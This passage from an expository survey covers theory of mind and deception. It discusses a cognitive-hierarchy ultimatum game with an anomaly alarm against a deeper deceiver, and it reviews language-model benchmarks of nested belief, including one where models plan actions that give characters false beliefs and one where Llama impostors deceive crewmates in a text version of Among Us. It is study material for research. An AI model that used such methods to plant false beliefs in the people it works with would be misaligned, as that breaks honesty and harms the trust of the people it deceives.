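*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses this model to study victims of deeper reasoners. A level 0 agent infers the other's preferences but assumes the other merely reacts. A level 1 agent also represents what a level 0 agent believes about it. If we count preferences as mental states, these levels correspond to first- and second-order theory of mind.

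Consider a repeated ultimatum game. A sender offers a high or a low share of some money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose a level 0 receiver considers two types of sender equally likely:

- A stubborn sender makes a low offer nine times out of ten, whatever happens.
- A flexible sender does the same after an acceptance, but after a refusal makes a high offer eight times out of ten.

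The receiver refuses twice and gets a low offer each time. A stubborn sender would make both low offers with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a flexible one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The receiver is now 95% sure that the sender is stubborn, concludes that refusing is pointless and accepts low offers from then on.

In fact the sender is level 1. It would have given in eventually, but it worked out what the receiver would infer from two low offers. The receiver applied Bayes' rule correctly but was misled because neither type it considered would make low offers to influence its beliefs. More evidence does not help, because the receiver can only use it to choose between the same two types. It cannot add the right type either, because a level 0 agent cannot represent someone who is modelling a level 0 agent.

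### Noticing a deception without understanding it

The receiver can still notice that something is wrong. Suppose the next 40 offers are all low. Either type would make about four high offers in 40 on average, and the chance of making none is only about 1.5%. The receiver therefore has good reason to doubt that the sender is either type, but still doesn't know what the sender is trying to do.

Alon and colleagues built this idea into the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). It adds an alarm that compares the other agent's behaviour with what the victim's model predicts, and a fallback policy for when the alarm goes off. The policy no longer relies on the victim's beliefs about the opponent. As Alon, in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, explains, the fallback depends on the game:

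- In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the victim plays the strategy with the best guaranteed result.
- In a game with some common interests, it stops cooperating for good. In the ultimatum game, this would mean refusing all further offers.

A receiver that refuses every offer loses its low shares, but the sender loses more. A sender that knows about the alarm therefore has a reason to make a high offer occasionally. It can still exploit the receiver, though less than before. In the ultimatum game and in a zero-sum game where only one player knew the payoffs, the mechanism led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation by deeper agents.

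The alarm can't be too sensitive or too lax. If it goes off at 1.5%, an honest but stubborn sender will occasionally trigger it by chance, and both players then lose all future income from the game. If it needs much stronger evidence, a deceiver can exploit the victim for longer. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive alarm might also explain some suspicious or conspiratorial thinking in people.

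### When deeper reasoning produces unfounded suspicion

An agent can reason more deeply instead of relying on an alarm, but this can make it suspect deception where there is none. Alon describes a simulated market in which a buyer feigns interest in the item it likes less, so that the seller will misjudge its preferences. A seller with enough theory of mind anticipates this and largely ignores what the buyer does. Its beliefs change less as a result, whereas the sceptical Ivan concluded the opposite of Donald's answers. Alon measures the change by the distance between the seller's probabilities before and after watching the buyer.

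A seller who ignores the buyer avoids being tricked, but also learns little when the buyer is sincere. In further work on similar games, agents with high levels of theory of mind saw through bluffs but also read intentions into random or harmless behaviour. Alon calls this overmentalising and compares it to paranoia. The comparison contradicts the common view that people with paranoid beliefs lack theory of mind or have an impaired form of it, although a simulation can only show that too much theory of mind would be enough to produce such behaviour.

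Alon presents this as different from Sarkadi's arms race. An investigator who reasons one order deeper catches more deceivers, but may also start to accuse honest people. Whether the extra order is worth it depends on how common deceivers are. The two results are compatible if deceivers are common in one society and rare in the other.

### The depth that pays and the depth that definitions require

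Under the formal definitions, an ordinary lie requires first-order theory of mind, a credible lie requires second-order and strong manipulation requires third-order. In the simulations, agents benefit mostly from the first two orders. The third often brings little extra profit, ranging from almost nothing in Limited Bidding to a modest gain in the three-player negotiations.

The definitions specify what an agent must represent for its act to count as manipulation, whoever the victim is, but in the simulations the useful depth of theory of mind depended on the other agent. In Colored Trails, agents gained nothing from going beyond first-order theory of mind when their partner or rival was order 0. A manipulator has to think about hiding its plan only if the victim might look for one, so full-blown manipulation should help most against victims who are fairly deep reasoners. Against other victims,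 a program could get the same results with less theory of mind, and the definitions would not count it as a manipulator.

Simulations can identify conditions that favour deeper theory of mind, such as changing circumstances, an opponent who reasons almost as deeply, and enough time to think. They cannot show whether real agents meet these conditions, but there is some direct evidence about people. De Weerd and colleagues cite estimates from experimental games that people reason about 1.5 steps ahead on average, or perhaps only 0.5. In their own experiment, 27 students played Colored Trails against programs of orders 0, 1 and 2, and used second-order reasoning without instruction when the program did. A deceiver of order 2 would therefore be ahead of most people in a simple game, but could lose that lead once its victims noticed what kind of opponent they faced.

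## Tests of language models built from epistemic logic

Researchers know a simulated agent's order of theory of mind because they program it, but nobody sets the order for a large language model, which learns from text. The model also has no list of formulas showing what it thinks others believe, so researchers can only give it tasks and compare its answers and actions with the correct ones. Epistemic logic is a good source of tasks because a program can nest belief and knowledge operators to any order and compute the right answer.

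### Generating questions and computing the answers

Early tests used well-known stories that psychologists had written for children, so a model may have seen them in its training data, along with the answers. Sileo and Lernould (2023), in *MindGames*, generated new problems from DEL instead. Their program chose a few people, set who could see what, and added public announcements. It then wrote a hypothesis with up to two nested attributions, such as "Alice can know whether Bob can know that Carol is muddy". It wrote each problem in English for the language model and in code for a model checker, which computed whether the hypothesis followed. The wording "can know" allows for people who fail to draw a conclusion that follows from what they know.

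The test had four settings with 400 problems each, and the correct answer was "true" for half of them. Larger GPT-3 models, with up to 174 billion parameters, did not clearly do better than smaller ones. GPT-4 solved 70% of a sample of only 20 problems, and two human researchers averaged 94%. In one problem, Robert hears an announcement that not everyone's forehead is muddy. GPT-4 wrongly denied that he could then know whether everyone's forehead was muddy.

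These models are long out of date, but two of Sileo and Lernould's observations still matter. A small network trained on 11,200 of the problems reached 83% accuracy, and they suspected that it had learned to use shortcuts in the wording. They also noted that the model checker solves every problem, yet we might hesitate to say it has a theory of mind. As with false-belief tasks, a correct answer doesn't show how the system found it.

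### Familiar puzzles with altered stories

A model could solve the muddy children puzzle by recognising it rather than by reasoning. To separate the two, *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) varies both the story and the logic. It uses three classic puzzles, including the muddy children, and four new stories with the same structure. In one new story, a coach tells ten gymnasts that at least one of them has reached the final, and each gymnast sees everyone's result except her own, so the reasoning is the same as in the muddy children puzzle.

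When everyone sees everyone else, a formula gives the answer. If k people have the property and the announcement is that at least q do, those k people first know in round k − q + 1, and the others know one round later. Gabay and colleagues also made irregular versions, choosing at random who saw whom. No formula works for these, so their solver eliminated possible worlds round by round.

Gabay and colleagues generated 200 puzzles for each of the seven stories, 100 in each version, for a total of 1,400. They tested nine models. The main analysis leaves out the five that scored close to chance on the standard muddy children puzzle. The table gives the F1 scores of the other four, averaged over the two possible answers, yes and no. A perfect model would score 1, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

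| Model | Classic story, standard | New story, standard | Classic story, irregular | New story, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Changing the story in the standard puzzles made almost no difference to these models' results, so the models were not just reproducing memorized text. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models match a puzzle to a familiar pattern and have limited ability to work out who knows what when no pattern fits.

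The second half of this conclusion is less secure because, as Gabay and colleagues acknowledge, the irregular puzzles also take more work to solve. All of them have ten people and an announcement that at least eight have the property, which leaves 56 possible worlds. To eliminate worlds, the solver has to work out who would know their own status in each one. No humans took the test, so we don't know how well a careful person would do. Testing models on irregular puzzles with three people, which would have at most eight worlds, would show whether unfamiliarity is a problem even when there is little to compute.

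The prompt also instructed models to answer first and explain afterwards. A model that does not reason before replying therefore had to answer without working through the problem. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6, one of the excluded models, scored only 46% on the muddy children.

### When four levels of nesting take only one

A test can also require less reasoning than it appears to. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" and classes it as fourth-order because it counts the reader's attribution of a belief to Amy.

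The effective order of a question about nested beliefs measures how much reasoning it really requires. The question is split into shorter ones: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. Each is matched to the latest event in the story that settles its answer, and the effective order is the number of different events. A question has full effective order if every added name brings in a new event.

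Suppose someone puts a cake in the fridge, then moves it to the cupboard, the shelf and the basket. In one story, all four people stay and watch together. In another, Dan leaves after the cake goes into the fridge, Carol after it goes into the cupboard, and Ben after it goes onto the shelf. Each time, the people who remain see who has left.

| Whose belief? | Answer if everyone stays | Answer if people leave one by one |
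|---|---|---|
| Amy's | basket (last move) | basket (last move) |
| Ben's, according to Amy | basket (last move) | shelf (third move) |
| Carol's, according to Ben, according to Amy | basket (last move) | cupboard (second move) |
| Dan's, according to Carol, according to Ben, according to Amy | basket (last move) | fridge (first move) |
| **Effective order** | **1** | **4** |

If every character stays throughout the story, the final Kripke model needs only one world. Every arrow leads back to that world, so the answer is the same whichever characters the question names. If the characters leave one by one, finding the answer means following arrows through four worlds. Even the Sally-Anne story allows a question that needs less nested reasoning than its wording suggests. "Where does Sally think Anne thinks the marble is?" names two people, but the marble's placement in the basket determines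 both beliefs.

You and colleagues checked the most deeply nested questions in three existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions checked | People named in each | Average effective order | Share with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Ignoring some of the names in a question can also give the right answer. In 85% of the Hi-ToM questions, the correct answer matched the object's actual location or the answer to a shorter question. You et al. note that full effective order does not rule out such coincidences, since two different events can put an object in the same place.

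They then wrote HopToM, a benchmark with 1,000 questions of full effective order, 200 at each order from one to five. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly without extended reasoning. Twenty people also answered questions about three of the stories, but they could not reread the stories, so their scores are not directly comparable with the models' scores.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
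|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The low scores are mostly due to the models answering without reasoning first. With extended reasoning switched on, the four models averaged 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. The answer format also mattered. On 900 questions that included some easier controls, giving the models seven options to choose from raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 34.0% to 92.4% but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 36.2% to 30.0%. A single HopToM score therefore does not measure a fixed depth of theory of mind.

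The logic also gives the answers to the shorter questions, so wrong answers can be compared with them. For two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, 75% and 50% of the wrong fourth-order answers, respectively, would have been correct for a question with fewer names.

You et al. also had language models translate each story into a record of who saw what and who was aware of it, then used an ordinary program to answer the nested questions. With extended reasoning, this method raised the average scores to 83.2% on fourth-order questions and 85.8% on fifth-order questions. When the researchers supplied correct records for a sample of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly, so the remaining errors in that sample came from the translation. The robot Pepper was similarly limited by its input, and it reasoned reliably once its cameras had registered the right events.

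### Choosing an action from what others know

A model can answer questions about beliefs without being able to use the answers. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested this with a game in which two players have to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. One word fits the first player's profession, one fits the second's, one loosely fits both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. Both players know who knows what:

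- If each knows the other's profession, the expected choice is the word that fits both.
- If only the first player knows the other's profession, it is the word for the second player's profession.
- If neither knows, it is the unrelated word.

Fourteen models played 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always made the expected choice in the first two conditions. Most models made it in only about 20–30% of games in the second condition and did worse in the third. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in the third condition unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Players often treated their private knowledge as if both players had it, which confuses K_i φ with common knowledge.

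However, the expected choices are the researchers' judgement and do not follow from the logic. Two players who always picked the unrelated word would win every game, but would count as making the expected choice only in the third condition.

### Planning to give someone a false belief

A deceiver needs to be able to bring about a particular belief in someone else. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill by reversing the usual false-belief task. The model receives a list of beliefs that characters should end up with, and it has to produce them by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms, without using conversation to persuade the characters.

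Some goals require one person to hold a false belief about what another believes. For example, the goal might be for Liam to believe that Ava thinks a clock is in the cupboard, when she knows it is in a drawer. The model could put the clock in the cupboard while both watch, send Liam out, and move the clock to the drawer in front of Ava. A program tracks the beliefs after every action, so it can check whether the plan worked.

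Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved at least one false belief. For each task, the models also answered questions about a ready-made story in which the same beliefs arose. A model passed this question version only if it answered every question about the story correctly. The percentages below cover the false-belief tasks and come from the published counts.

| Model | Achieved the beliefs by acting | Answered all the questions |
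|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Four models scored similarly on the questions but very differently on the acting tasks, so a test with questions alone would have missed the difference. Forty people each did 15 of the acting tasks with a click-and-drag interface, after passing two simple ones. On false-belief tasks, the people did better than every model except GPT-5, although their lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically significant. Both people and models were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones.

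GPT-5 failed the question version of 102 false-belief tasks, but in 74 of them it could plan actions that brought about the beliefs. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may help them with planning tasks. Another possibility is that a planner can choose a simple route to the goal, while the story in the question version may be more complicated.

The tasks are easier than real deception in two ways. First, the characters always go where the model sends them and have no goals of their own. Second, the required beliefs are only about people, objects and the characters' beliefs about them. No character has to remain unaware of the model's plan, although Leturc and Bonnet's definition of manipulation requires this. The researchers also give the model its goals, so the tasks don't test whether it would choose to deceive anyone.

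### Nested knowledge as a goal for a team

*EnactToM* tests cooperation between two to four agents in a simulated household. Each agent has private information and can send only a few messages. A goal might require both p, that a bowl is on the table, and K_a K_b p, that agent a knows that agent b knows this. To check that such a task is solvable, a compiler turns each nested formula into a single symbol, as in Muise and colleagues' method, and an ordinary planning program looks for a plan. Agent b can make K_b p true by seeing the bowl on the table, and K_a K_b p true by messaging agent a, which counts towards b's limit.

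The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them in a "hard" set. On the hard set, none of the seven models solved any task in all three of its attempts, yet they answered an average of 45.0% of the questions about what their partners knew. The table gives the average success per attempt, in per cent:

| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: answering | Hard: acting | Hard: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
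| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

The last three rows count missing runs as failures. Each set has 150 tasks, but the percentages and their margins of error are consistent with only 40 per set.

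The gap between answering and acting is much less general than the hard set suggests. On the standard set, both Gemini models were better at acting than at answering, and every model answered more questions correctly on the hard set than on the standard set. The way the tasks were made probably explains part of this. A coding agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples. For the hard set, 90% of the examples were tasks that earlier models had failed to carry out. This selected for tasks that are hard to carry out, whether or not the questions about them are hard.

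In a sample of 40 failures, 37 came from poor handling of who knew what. Physical obstacles were not the main cause, because every task had to be solvable by agents who shared all their private information. In one case, an agent knew which cabinet a picture frame should go to but told nobody until turn 16, after a teammate had already put it on the wrong one.

The score for acting does not directly measure nested knowledge either. A task counts as solved once the objects are in the right state, even if K_a K_b p is false. The benchmark also bases the required depth on the nesting in the goal, a kind of measure that You and colleagues found unreliable. However, in a manual check, the depth was judged valid in 49 of 50 tasks.

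### What a false statement reveals about beliefs

Researchers have to infer a speaker's beliefs from what the speaker says, which is difficult even when the speaker seems to use language competently. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models Moore sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Like people, the models generally found these odder than ordinary sentences but less odd than contradictions. The models accepted Moore sentences much more often when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet and so was not vouching for its truth.

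Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what they would say in various situations and, separately, which situations a speaker might be in. The two sets of answers were inconsistent, because the models judged that a speaker might say a Moore sentence in a situation where the models would not have said it themselves. Their written reasoning mostly applied a remembered rule about Moore's paradox. A model can therefore judge an utterance correctly without working out what the speaker believes.

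The same problem arises with lies. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us. Impostors secretly kill crewmates, and the survivors meet to discuss whom to eject. Another model, Gemini, classified 34,882 utterances from these meetings and labelled 98% as directives, which try to get others to do something. Factual claims made up 1.7% of impostors' utterances and 0.5% of crewmates'. Gemini classified each utterance three times and chose the same speech act all three times in only 40.9% of cases.

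Gemini was more consistent about deception, with identical labels for 87.2% of utterances, and it agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50. Of the utterances it classified as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal statements. Another 2.2% were falsehoods, 0.7% were concealment, and the rest were unclassifiable. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, but no kind of deception predicted who won.

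These figures describe what the agents said. Sakama and colleagues' definitions also depend on what a speaker believes and intends. Suppose an impostor a tells a crewmate b, "I was in Medbay the whole time" (σ), when it was in fact in Electrical. The game log proves that σ is false, but several explanations fit:

| Explanation | What has to be true of the speaker |
|---|---|
| Honest mistake | B_a σ |
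| Bullshit | ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ |
| Lie | B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ |
| Lie about truthfulness | B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b B_a σ |
| Stock denial | no particular belief about what b thinks |

If the agent's record of recent events includes the visit to Electrical, it might rule out a mistake, but it would not show that the agent represents the crewmate's beliefs. A model that has learned to name another room whenever someone accuses it would produce the same sentence. Milkowski and Weninger warn that language models can produce deceptive-looking patterns without intent, because training rewards plausible and cautious replies.

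Equivocation is even harder to interpret. If the vague statement is true, the nearest formal category is the half-truth, which requires the speaker to believe that the hearer will draw a particular false conclusion. Equivocation, the most common label in the experiment, may therefore require more nested beliefs than a simple lie, although vague wording provides less evidence of them. Gemini also found mostly equivocation when it classified the speech of crewmates, who had no secret role to hide, so the label may partly measure vagueness.

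A stronger test would vary what the hearer knows. Researchers could run the same game twice, once with a crewmate who saw the impostor in Electrical and once with a crewmate who did not, and tell the impostor whether it was seen. An impostor that tracks the crewmate's beliefs should claim to have been in Medbay only in the second game, whereas one that relies on a stock denial would give the same denial in both. A program based on DEL could generate many such pairs of games and compute what each player believes before anyone speaks.
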